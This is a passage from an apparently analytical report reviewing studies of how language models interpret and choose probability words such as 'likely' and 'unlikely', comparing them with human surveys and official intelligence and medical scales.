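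A study's design affects its results. The prompt can show the word alone or in a sentence. It can ask what the writer meant or how probable the event is, and the answers can differ if the model has information about the event. Researchers also choose the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, so repeating the question adds little. They also choose which human norm to compare the model with. Average estimates for "unlikely" ranged from 16 to 48 percent in the human studies described earlier, so a model can match one norm and miss another by 30 points.

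### Early tests

The first test, by Sileo and Moens (2022) in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, had GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019, choose between probability words rather than give numbers. It used pairs of statements for which people had already estimated how probable the second was, given the first. Sileo and Moens rewrote the second statement with either a correct or a wrong probability word. After a sentence about a man in a white shirt taking a picture, the correct version read "It is certain that a man takes a picture", and a wrong one might use "unlikely". The correct word was the one whose median value in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people was closest to the estimate, and the wrong word was at least 40 points off. A model passed if it rated the correct version as the more plausible text.

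GPT-2 answered 46 percent of the items correctly and RoBERTa 53 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two researchers got about 90 percent right on a sample of 100 items. Further training on such examples raised RoBERTa to 84 percent. A harder set of items required combining probability words. For example, two events cannot be jointly likely if one is impossible. After training on the simpler version of that set, RoBERTa matched the researchers there but scored only 61 percent on the original items. Small models of that generation had evidently not picked up the usual values of probability words from ordinary text, though they could learn them with further training.

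*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) put the 17 phrases from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into 15 short sentences, including one about Kent's military airfield, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a probability each time. GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from those of the survey's 123 respondents on 11 phrases, and GPT-4's on 12. GPT-4's median was 15 percentage points from the human median for "likely" and 10 points away for "probable", "unlikely" and "little chance". The two medians were identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people, although GPT-4 was the more capable model.

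The counts of 11 and 12 overstate the disagreement. One of the 11 phrases was "probable", for which GPT-3.5's median was only 5 points from the human median. A test on 15 answers per phrase can also miss real differences, so the remaining phrases do not necessarily match. Because Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, the 15 answers show how much a model's reading varies between sentences, not between repeats of the same question.

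A bigger problem is that the question invites the model to add its own view of the event. The prompt gave a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked the model what it thought the probability of this was. This may not matter for a product launch by unnamed people, but another statement was about museums getting crowded at weekends, which most museums do.

### Gendered and Chinese prompts

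Tang and colleagues also tested whether the subject's gender or the language of the prompt changed the numbers. For gender, they wrote ten sentences about daily habits, such as taking the bus to work, each in a "he" and a "she" version. Swapping the pronoun made almost no difference. The only exception they list is GPT-4's numbers for "probably", but the medians were the same and the p-value was 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

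They nevertheless report that the models diverged more from people in gendered settings. That comparison cannot show that gender caused the differences, because the sentences about "he" or "she" and the neutral ones have different content (film festivals, art exhibitions, a restaurant's prices). The differences were also small, such as 4 points for "almost no chance" and 5 for "little chance" in GPT-3.5.

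Language had a larger effect. When the researchers translated the neutral sentences into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models. The median for "very good chance" moved by 15 points in GPT-3.5 and 10 in GPT-4, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. Baidu's ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, was 40 points from the human norm on "we doubt". Translation may explain the results for that phrase, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect it will rain" suggests that rain is probable.

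The human norm in these comparisons came from an English-language survey. ERNIE-4 differed from it significantly on 12 of the 17 phrases, but Chinese readers might differ from it too. Without a survey of Chinese speakers on the Chinese phrases, it is unclear whether the models misread them or read them as Chinese speakers do. Either way, a model may assign different probabilities to the phrases in a report when it reads the report in translation.

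### What it means to agree with people

Some studies report that models agree with people more closely than people agree with one another. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues, 2024) framed the test as a game in which one player picks a phrase to convey a probability, such as 63 percent, and the other tries to recover the number from the phrase alone. The researchers took the first role. People and GPT-4 took the second, with the same 23 phrases presented as either medical or investment advice.

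For each person, the researchers added up the distances between that person's 23 answers and everyone else's. GPT-4's total was below the median person's in both settings, so it was closer to the group than a typical member was. The setting had little effect on the numbers for either people or GPT-4. People's answers were less spread out along the scale, rising about 8 points for every 10 that GPT-4's rose. This comparison leaves out one phrase in each setting, "low risk" for investments and "not certain" for medicine, because GPT-4's number for it was far from the human median.

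Agreeing with people better than they agree with one another is easier than it sounds. Suppose people's answers for a word have an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and a model always answers μ + b, where b is its bias. The average squared gaps are:

between the model and a random person = σ² + b²

between two random people = 2σ²

The model therefore does better than a typical person whenever its bias is smaller than σ, the standard deviation of people's answers. This is easy to achieve because people disagree so much. Wintle and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely", so a model could read the word 20 points too high and still do better than a typical person.

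The size of the bias is more informative. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly et al., 2024) tested ten models and found that the bias was small in most of them. Its prompts avoided the ambiguity in the question about the launch by naming a speaker, as in "Maria believes it is unlikely that her boss owns a blue car", and asking for the probability from the speaker's point of view. Nobody could know whether the claim was true, so the answer could depend only on the word. Ninety-four Americans answered the same kind of question for 14 expressions.

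Seven models' average answers differed from the human averages by between 4 and 7 points across the expressions. Google's Gemini was the closest, with a gap of 4.1 points, followed by GPT-4 with 4.6. Individual people differed from the human averages by 8.9 points on average. Three smaller models had larger gaps of 12 points for Llama 3 8B and more than 20 for OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B. Random answers would give a gap of about 25.

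The models' answers varied much less than people's. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the range covering the middle half of the answers was up to 13 times narrower than for people. Raising the temperature widened this range a great deal for GPT-4o but hardly at all for GPT-4. If someone asks such a model how readers will interpret "unlikely", its answer will be a reasonable average but won't show that readers disagree.

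### Nineteen models and eleven words

The largest and most recent test is in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026), which gave 19 models eleven words, from "impossible" to "certain", and collected ten answers per word from each. Eleven models were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three were versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5, and five were open models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba. The researchers left the temperature at each provider's default to match ordinary use. The human norm was Mosteller and Youtz's pooled set from 1990.

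The prompt presented each word without a sentence around it and asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen. It explained that 0 means the event definitely won't happen, 50 is a coin flip, and 100 means it definitely will. Petridis and colleagues added this explanation because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests. A second version of the prompt also asked for a short reason for the number.

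The models' average values rank the words in the same order as people's do. They matched the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" with almost no variation, but this is weak evidence because the prompt had just defined 0, 50 and 100 in nearly those terms. The other eight words are stronger evidence because the prompt gave no hint of their values.

The models differed most from the human norm on "possible", which they put at about 51 percent on average, compared with about 37 for people. They also disagreed with one another more about this word than about any other, which fits the evidence that its meaning is the least stable among people too. When the researchers asked the models for reasons, several of the stronger ones, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied much more from one answer to the next on "possible", while their numbers for most other words hardly changed.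 Writing an explanation probably led the models sometimes to the strict sense of the word and sometimes to the conversational one, but ten answers per model are too few to show two separate clusters.

Models also gave higher numbers than people for both positive and negative words. If two words are exact opposites, their numbers should add up to 100. Petridis and colleagues report how far each pair falls short of that, for models and for people. Half the difference between the models' sum and people's sum is how much higher the models' numbers were, on average, for each word in the pair.

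| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" and "unlikely" | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |
| "Probable" and "improbable" | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| "Very likely" and "very unlikely" | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| "Certain" and "impossible" | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 point |

These differences are small, and much of them may come from the choice of norm. The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 95.7, which is 11 points above Mosteller and Youtz's sum but about one point below the 97 that Wintle and colleagues got for the bare words in 2019. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's use of the words may have changed since the studies behind their norm. For this pair, at least, the evidence that models generally shift upward depends on which humans they are compared with.

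The abstract of the paper gives more weight to another finding, that models especially inflate negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The tests support this only weakly. Across the 19 models, the rise for negative words exceeded the rise for positive ones by a mean of 2.1 points and a median of 0.9 points. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.067, and the difference was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The body of the paper describes the pattern as "suggestive rather than established".

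Two features of the data weaken it further. The mean is more than twice the median, which suggests that a few models account for much of the effect, and two small ones, Alibaba's Qwen-14B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, differed most from people on these words. The tests also treat the 19 models as independent, although eleven come from one company and probably share much of their training. There is stronger evidence that any gap a model showed between negative and positive words tended to shrink when it had to explain itself, which happened in 13 of the 19 models (p = 0.006).

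Asking for reasons made most models' answers steadier, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. It also exposed failures unrelated to the meaning of a word, which the numbers alone would not have revealed. For "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave a number near zero, sometimes 50 with the explanation that the prompt gave no context, and once 90. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent in one answer because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

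Petridis and colleagues warn that the shift could mislead patients. If a model uses "side effects are unlikely" for a higher probability than the reader infers, the reader gets false reassurance. This argument depends on readers matching the 1990 norm, and on models writing "unlikely" for the same probabilities they report when asked what the word means. Checking the second assumption requires a test in the other direction, from numbers to words.

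### Interference from prior knowledge

In a second experiment, Belem and colleagues tested how models interpret probability words when they have information about the claim. They replaced the unknowable claims about Maria's boss with 60 simple facts and falsehoods. For example, a speaker might believe it "likely" that the Mona Lisa is by Leonardo da Vinci, or that it is by Tintoretto. The model still had to judge how probable the speaker thinks the claim is, so its answer should be the same for either painter.

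The six best models' answers averaged 7.0 points lower for false claims than for true ones. People showed a much smaller gap. The researchers also scored each answer by the share of people in the first experiment who had chosen the same number. When the claims had known answers, this score fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points for the models and by 0.9 for people.

The size of the gap depended on the word. It was typically about 6 points for "uncertain" but 49.5 for "possible". People disagree about "possible" because it is vague. That vagueness also leaves a reader little to go on except the claim itself, and the models seem to have relied on what they had learned about the claim.

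Further checks supported the result. On 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models gave lower numbers for false claims, with gaps from 5.9 points in OLMo 7B to 17.3 in Llama 3 70B. When the researchers repeated the main experiment at a higher temperature, the gap was about 11 points for GPT-4o, 12 for GPT-4 and 28 for the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. They also asked four of the models directly whether each claim was true, false or unknown. These models gave the expected answer at least 90 percent of the time, so the truth of a claim is a reasonable stand-in for how the model would classify it.

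The distortion also appears in ordinary writing tasks. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, each about scientists who found something "probable" after a year-long study, and asked for a headline. For the finding that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that the scientists "conclude" it in a "comprehensive" study. For the finding that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". When the researchers asked about the two claims separately, ChatGPT agreed with the first and disagreed with the second.

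Many readers will prefer those headlines because the vaccination claim is false. A reader judging whether something is true should combine the writer's judgment with everything else they know. But someone who asks for a summary of a report wants to know what its writer thought. Keeping the writer's probability word matters most to that reader when an analyst writes "likely" because of information that contradicts what was generally believed when the model was trained.

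It is unclear how far this applies to intelligence judgments. The experiment used trivia with settled answers, while most intelligence judgments concern events on which a model has only weak prior information, so the distortion could be smaller. The ten models were also from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 test by Petridis and colleagues does not show whether newer models have improved in this respect, because it presented probability words without attaching them to claims.

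### Medical risk terms

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compared models with medicine's own official scale of probability words. In March 2025, the researchers sent ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated patient questions about ten terms, varying how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

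When not required to give a number, the models usually didn't. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave none in about 93 percent of their answers, Grok 2.0 in 76 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31 percent. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.6, and a serious condition by 3.3. The researchers then instructed the models to give a single probability, and compared the results with an earlier pooled analysis of how lay people interpret the terms and with the European Commission's guidance on describing side effects.

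| Term | Lay readers | European Commission | Average of four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" | 84.3% | not defined | 82.2% | 77.0–90.0% |
| "Likely" | 71.9% | not defined | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% |
| "Common" | 58.7% | 1–10% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% |
| "Possible" | 43.3% | not defined | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% |
| "Unlikely" | 17.7% | not defined | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% |
| "Uncommon" | 17.6% | 0.1–1% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% |
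| "Rare" | 10.0% | 0.01–0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% |

The models agreed with lay readers, and with one another, on "likely" and "unlikely". Their average was about 3 points lower than people's for "likely" and 1.5 points higher for "unlikely", so there was no general upward shift. For "possible", the models averaged 30 percent and people 43, a difference in the opposite direction from the 2026 test. The four models' values for that word spread over more than 40 points, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

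Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay interpretations than to the official guidance. This is true of "uncommon" but less clear for the other terms. The models' average for "rare" was 4.2 percent, which is closer in percentage points to the official ceiling of 0.1 percent than to the lay average of 10 percent, but is 42 times the ceiling and less than half the lay average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.5 percent for "common" is closer to the official 10 percent than to the lay 58.7 percent in both absolute and relative terms. The models' estimates were between the official limits and the lay figures, so a patient who asks a chatbot what "common" means on a leaflet that follows the guidance could get an answer several times too high.

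The wording of the question also affected the numbers. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the number changed significantly when the condition was more serious or the patient more anxious, although a term's official meaning does not depend on how anxious the patient is.

### Model numbers on the official scales

No published study appears to compare models' readings directly with Directive 203, the UK's Probability Yardstick or NATO's scale. The studies above use human norms, except the medical one, which uses an official scale for the frequency of side effects. Their numbers still allow a rough comparison, and the medical study is the most useful because it gives each model's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" separately.

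The four averages for "likely" run from 66.8 to 74.2 percent, and all of them fall within the range for that word on each of the three scales. The same is not true of "unlikely", and the table shows which official term covers each model's number.

| Model | Number for "unlikely" | US term | UK term | NATO term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 18.0% | "very unlikely" | "highly unlikely" | "unlikely" |
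| Grok 2.0 | 18.5% | "very unlikely" | "highly unlikely" | "unlikely" |
| Gemini 2.0 | 20.0% | on the border of "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | "highly unlikely" | "unlikely" |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.5% | "unlikely" | none (gap between ranges) | "unlikely" |

All four models' averages fall within NATO's range of 10 to 40 percent, only one is clearly inside the US range of 20 to 45, and none reaches the British range of about 25 to 35. The US result should not carry much weight, because the averages are within 2 points of the range's lower limit. ODNI also described its chart as one that "approximates" the link between words and percentages, in explanatory text that *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces. The British result is firmer, because the averages are 4.5 to 7 points below the range.

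The 2026 test supports the same conclusion. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 95.7, and both were above Mosteller and Youtz's values of 69 and 16. "Unlikely" therefore averaged at most about 27 percent, or about 21 percent if both words exceeded the earlier values by the same amount. An average of 21 percent would be just inside the US range and below the British one.

Human readers show this mismatch too, since their averages for "unlikely" mostly fall outside the British range. It is good for a public chatbot to use probability words much as the public does, but an agency needs a model that follows the agency's own scale, and the two aims conflict for some words.

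Some researchers are deliberately training models to use probability words as the public does. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches confidence levels to phrases using a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which averages how people read 35 common expressions. This training could make a model's wording clearer to ordinary readers, but it may not bring that wording closer to an intelligence scale unless developers replace the averages with the scale's official ranges.

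The gap for "unlikely" matters most when several judgments are combined. Suppose a British assessment calls each of two independent setbacks "unlikely", and the analyst means 30 percent, the middle of the official range. The chance of avoiding both is 0.70 × 0.70, or 49 percent. A model that takes "unlikely" to mean 19 percent would calculate 0.81 × 0.81, or 66 percent, and could report that the plan will "likely" avoid both setbacks, although the analyst's figures imply slightly less than an even chance.

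## Which words language models choose for a given probability

A model writing an assessment has to choose a word for a probability, and it may do this badly even if it interprets such words well. It could read "unlikely" as 20 percent every time and still write "unlikely" for anything between 5 and 45 percent. Writers also have more freedom than readers, because someone with a 40 percent chance in mind could call it "unlikely", "possible" or "a real chance", and each phrase would suggest a different number to readers.

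An analyst needs to use a word for the same probability every time, even if that usage is unusual. Colleagues who knew how Kent's photo-interpreters used "possible" could adjust for it, but nobody can adjust for a writer whose "likely" means 60 percent in one report and 85 percent in the next. Readers also compare reports over time and take a shift from "unlikely" to "likely" as a sign that the situation has changed. If the wording varies when the estimate has not, they will see changes that did not happen.

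### From a sample of observations to a phrase

Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 in this direction with small sets of data. One prompt listed the heights of 20 specimens from an unknown population and asked GPT-4 to complete a sentence about the next specimen. The choices were that its height "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not" below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights were below 99, so the sample suggests a probability of 60 percent. The researchers varied the subject, the spread of the numbers and the interval in question, and sometimes offered only three phrases ("likely", "maybe" and "unlikely"). This gave 360 prompts, which they scored with four measures:

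- **Pair-wise consistency** compares two prompts that cover all outcomes between them, such as "below 99" and "above 99". The answers must be opposites, such as "likely" and "unlikely", or "maybe" both times. Random choices would pass about 27 percent of the time.
- **Monotonicity consistency** uses five prompts in which the interval steadily widens or narrows. The phrases must never move in the wrong direction, but repeating a phrase is allowed. Random choices would pass about 6 percent of the time.
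- **Empirical consistency** requires the phrase whose range contains the sample proportion. With five phrases, "maybe" covers 41 to 61 percent and "likely" covers everything above that up to 92. Random choices would pass about 27 percent of the time.
- **Empirical monotonicity consistency** compares two neighbouring prompts. The phrase must change in the same direction as the correct phrase, and stay the same when the correct phrase does. Random choices would pass between 27 and 37 percent of the time, depending on how often the correct phrase changes.

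These chance levels follow from the scoring rules and the number of phrases. Tang and colleagues estimated their chance levels by simulating random choices. They report that GPT-4 scored well above chance on all four measures, with a nearly perfect score on monotonicity but scores well below 100 percent on the other three.

That score was misleading, because GPT-4 often gave the same phrase to all five prompts. In the heights example, the shares of specimens below 99, 96, 93, 89 and 80 are 60, 40, 30, 10 and 10 percent, so the correct phrases are "maybe", "unlikely" twice, and "almost certainly not" twice. Answering "maybe" every time would earn a perfect monotonicity score, because the answers never change in the wrong direction. It would also pass every pair-wise test, because "maybe" counts as its own opposite. But it would get only one of five answers right on empirical consistency, and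 two of four comparisons right on empirical monotonicity, where GPT-4's scores fell steeply.

Empirical consistency is the measure closest to what an analyst needs, but GPT-4 was not given the ranges used for scoring. The scoring counted "likely" as an error at 60 percent, although the US, UK and NATO scales all allow it. A low score may therefore reflect either erratic word choice or consistent use of a different scale. Telling GPT-4 to compute the probability first improved empirical consistency by 0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations but did not significantly improve the other measures.

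GPT-4's performance also depended on how many phrases it could choose from. It did better on pair-wise consistency with five phrases than with three, although random choices would do worse with five. It did better on the two empirical measures with three. These results come from one 2023 model at a temperature of zero, so they do not show whether GPT-4 would choose the same phrase again at an ordinary temperature.

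### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues joined the two directions in a round trip, using the same 19 models as in their word-to-number test. One trial has four steps:

1. The researchers draw a whole number from 0 to 100 at random, say 43.
2. They tell the model that this is a probability and ask for a single word or short phrase that describes it. Suppose the model answers "about even".
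3. In a separate query that does not mention 43, they ask what probability "about even" represents. Suppose the model answers 50.
4. The round-trip error is the distance between the two numbers, |43 − 50| = 7.

If the model had chosen "unlikely" in the second step and read it as 20 in the third, the error would have been 23. The test measures only whether a model is consistent with itself. A model that called 70 percent "unlikely" and then read "unlikely" as 70 would have no error, though it would mislead human readers.

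A model could also ignore the number it was given and still get a respectable result. Suppose the drawn number X is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the model always returns the same number c. X falls below c with probability c/100 and is then c/2 away on average, and the same reasoning applies above c. The average error is therefore

E|X − c| = (c² + (100 − c)²) / 200

If the given probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a model that always answers "even chance", taken as 50, is off by 25 points on average. No other fixed answer has a lower average error, and random guessing is off by about 33. Petridis and colleagues therefore took 25 as the error a model has to beat, since a model can reach it without using the given probability.

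A perfectly consistent model may still have some error because it has only a few words to choose from. Suppose its final answers take k distinct values. The best it can do is to divide the scale into k equal bands, each of width w = 100/k, and return the middle of whichever band the drawn number falls in. The error is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to w/2, so it averages w/4:

lowest possible average error = w/4 = 25/k

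With one value this gives 25 again, and with four it gives 6.25, so an error of 7 on the number 43 could come from a consistent model with a small vocabulary.

Each model made 150 round trips, five for each of 30 drawn numbers. The table gives the results for ten models. The last column gives an estimate of how many different phrases the model used when given the same number five times.

| Model | Distinct values (k) | Lowest possible error | Average error | Phrases per five attempts |
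|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 | 2.2 |

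The large models are quite self-consistent. GPT-5.4 used only nine distinct values but came within 2.2 points of the lowest error possible with nine, closer than any other model got to its own limit. A large k, the number of distinct values, doesn't by itself show that a model is better, because a model that reads the same phrase differently across attempts also produces more distinct values. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had the most, 23, and an average error of 8.3.

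Size seems to explain much of the difference. Error was 4.6 points for GPT-5, 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Google's Gemma 4 had an error of 7.6 points in its 26B version and 20.7 in its 8B version. However, each family has only two or three sizes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Opus 4.5.

Four small models had errors above 25, but they may have been no worse than a constant answer. With only 30 drawn numbers, always answering 50 could easily give an average error anywhere from 20 to 30. Petridis and colleagues also re-paired each model's final numbers with the drawn numbers at random 5,000 times, to see how often these pairings did as well as the real one. This almost never happened for Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano. It happened about once in 100 shuffles for Llama 3 8B and once in ten for Mistral 7B, so Mistral's results are indistinguishable from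 chance.

Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano evidently respond to the number, so their large errors must have another cause. Occasionally reversing the scale would produce such errors, since reading "very unlikely" as 90 instead of 10 adds 80 points of error in a single trial. GPT-5.4 nano did confuse the direction of the scale when the researchers asked it for reasons. It chose phrases fairly consistently, and Petridis and colleagues trace its failure to the step where it converts words to numbers.

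Average error does not measure how consistently a model chooses its phrases. GPT-5.4 chose nearly the same phrase each time it was given the same number, whereas Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts. Even an average error of 4.5 points may be too large at the ends of an official scale, since "almost certain" is only 4 points wide in Directive 203. An average over the whole range also cannot show whether GPT-5.5 reliably uses different words for 90 and 97 percent.

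### The same hedge in different tasks

In ordinary use, a language model answers a question and chooses its own hedge, such as "probably" or "I think", without being given a probability to describe. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such a hedge goes with the same internal confidence from one task to the next. The test does not require models to use hedges as people do. If a model always used "perhaps" to mean that it was nearly sure, the word would still be informative.

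Thirteen models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered questions from 11 datasets that differed in subject, format and difficulty. The prompt asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence when the model was uncertain. Liu and Cohan then sampled more answers to each question and had another model check whether they contradicted the original sentence:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (sampled answers that contradict it / all sampled answers)

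A hedge's value for a given model and dataset is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If "probably" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8. Sentences without a hedge form their own category. The earlier *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) instead used the share of answers containing the hedge that were correct. That share depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on how it uses the word.

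Liu and Cohan estimated each hedge's value on one part of a dataset and compared it with the confidence of sentences containing the same hedge elsewhere. The average error was 8 to 16 points on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and 12 to 29 points on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 to 26 points, so what its "probably" meant on one kind of question was a poor guide to what it meant on another.

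Part of this increase may be harmless. A word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, and a writer who follows an official scale exactly could average 60 percent on hard questions and 75 percent on easy ones without misusing it. The data partly fit this explanation. A hedge's value tended to be higher on datasets where the model got more answers right, with a correlation of at least 0.6 for eight of the 13 models. But a reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the question was hard for the model, so the word is less informative than it seems.

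The hedges also had similar values. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of a model's hedge values was typically between 8 and 29 percent of their average, although the confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had among the smallest errors on other datasets, 13 and 12 points, but their hedge values were also the closest together. If all of a model's hedges go with about the same confidence, their values will carry over to new tasks with little error, but a reader will learn very little from which one the model chooses. The same weakness let GPT-4 do well on monotonicity by repeating itself.

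Hedges could still be useful if their order stayed the same, so that "probably" always signalled more confidence than "possibly". Liu and Cohan measured this with a rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most models scored 0.68 or higher, but the correlation fell for most of them when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
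|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 points | 20 points | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Apart from Qwen3-1.7B, these models distinguished fairly stably between hedging and not hedging, but ordered the hedges only weakly. Larger models within a family generally had more stable values, though not more widely separated ones. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models in a prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the hedges bunched together even more in all four.

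Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found a similar dependence on the task when they interpreted models' hedges using human norms. They compiled average human values for 115 expressions, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of hedges to use, and tested whether hedges with higher human values went with correct answers. The human values predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues therefore fit separate values for each model, using its record of right and wrong answers. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that these values would need rechecking on each new kind of question.

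### Choosing from an official scale

Putting an official scale in the prompt might remove much of this variation, but there appears to be no published test of this with Directive 203, the UK's Probability Yardstick or NATO's scale. The Cipher Brief's trial with ChatGPT covered only one question. *ClimateX* (2023) used an official scale from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but that scale rates confidence, from "very low" to "very high", rather than likelihood. The models also had to identify the rating that experts had given to a statement from the panel's reports, rather than choose a word for a given probability.

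The closest test is *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), which asked nine models to describe the output of a simulated prediction system with one of seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". These terms match the IPCC's likelihood scale, but the researchers took them from a review of risk communication and did not give the models the IPCC's percentages. Each prompt contained 100 probabilities sampled around a central value between 5 and 95 percent, and a setting such as a flood, a cancer diagnosis or a restaurant recommendation. The model also chose one of seven terms for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Analysts similarly separate likelihood from analytic confidence.

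The researchers repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures. The models generally chose the same term for the same input, but their choices were poorly calibrated, especially for certainty. Raising the temperature made the choices considerably less consistent but slightly better calibrated.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured calibration by checking whether a model's terms followed the order of the probabilities, so that it did not use "likely" for a lower value than "unlikely". They also deducted points if the model left some terms unused, which can penalize correct usage. The IPCC reserves "virtually certain" for 99 percent and above and "exceptionally unlikely" for 1 percent and below, but the central values in the test ranged only from 5 to 95 percent. A model that followed the IPCC's percentages would have used only five of the seven terms and lost points for it. The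 deduction was mild, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

In another version, the prompt gave the central value and the amount of data behind it, so the model no longer had to work them out from 100 numbers. The setting then mattered less, but the calibration problem remained. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in converting the number to a word. Six of the nine models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the overall finding may not hold for a model such as GPT-5.4, which was also tested and did well on the round trip. The finding is also weak evidence about prompts that include the percentages, since matching 85 percent to a printed range of 80 to 95 is much easier than choosing a term from a bare list.

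An agency could ask the model for a number and have ordinary software look up the term, instead of letting the model choose it. A program using the Directive 203 ranges would print "very likely" for 85 percent every time, whatever the subject. Any remaining problem would be with the number, since the model might not give 85 percent again when asked a second time, or 85 percent might be a poor estimate.

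## Stated confidence checked against known answers

To find out whether 85 percent is a good estimate, researchers need claims whose truth they already know. They usually take exam or trivia questions with an answer key, ask a model for an answer and its confidence, and mark each answer right or wrong. They can then calculate calibration and discrimination from the marks and the stated confidences.

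Many of the judgments that analysts make, such as whether a source is lying or what a foreign leader intends, can't be checked against an answer key. Exam questions are also easier. One of the options in a multiple-choice question is always right, whereas the truth may be missing from an analyst's list of hypotheses. The answers to published questions are also often in the model's training text, so the test may mostly measure how well a model recognizes which answers it has memorized, not how well it weighs incomplete evidence. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore only modest evidence that a model's confidence in its assessments is justified.

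### Results from 2022 and 2023

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a model to answer arithmetic questions, such as 877 + 47, and give its confidence in each answer as a percentage. In one version, it used words instead. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than ordered labels from "lowest" to "highest". The ordinary meaning of the labels evidently didn't help the model, because it learned what each one stood for from the examples. This is somewhat encouraging for an agency that wants to train a model on its official scale of probability words.

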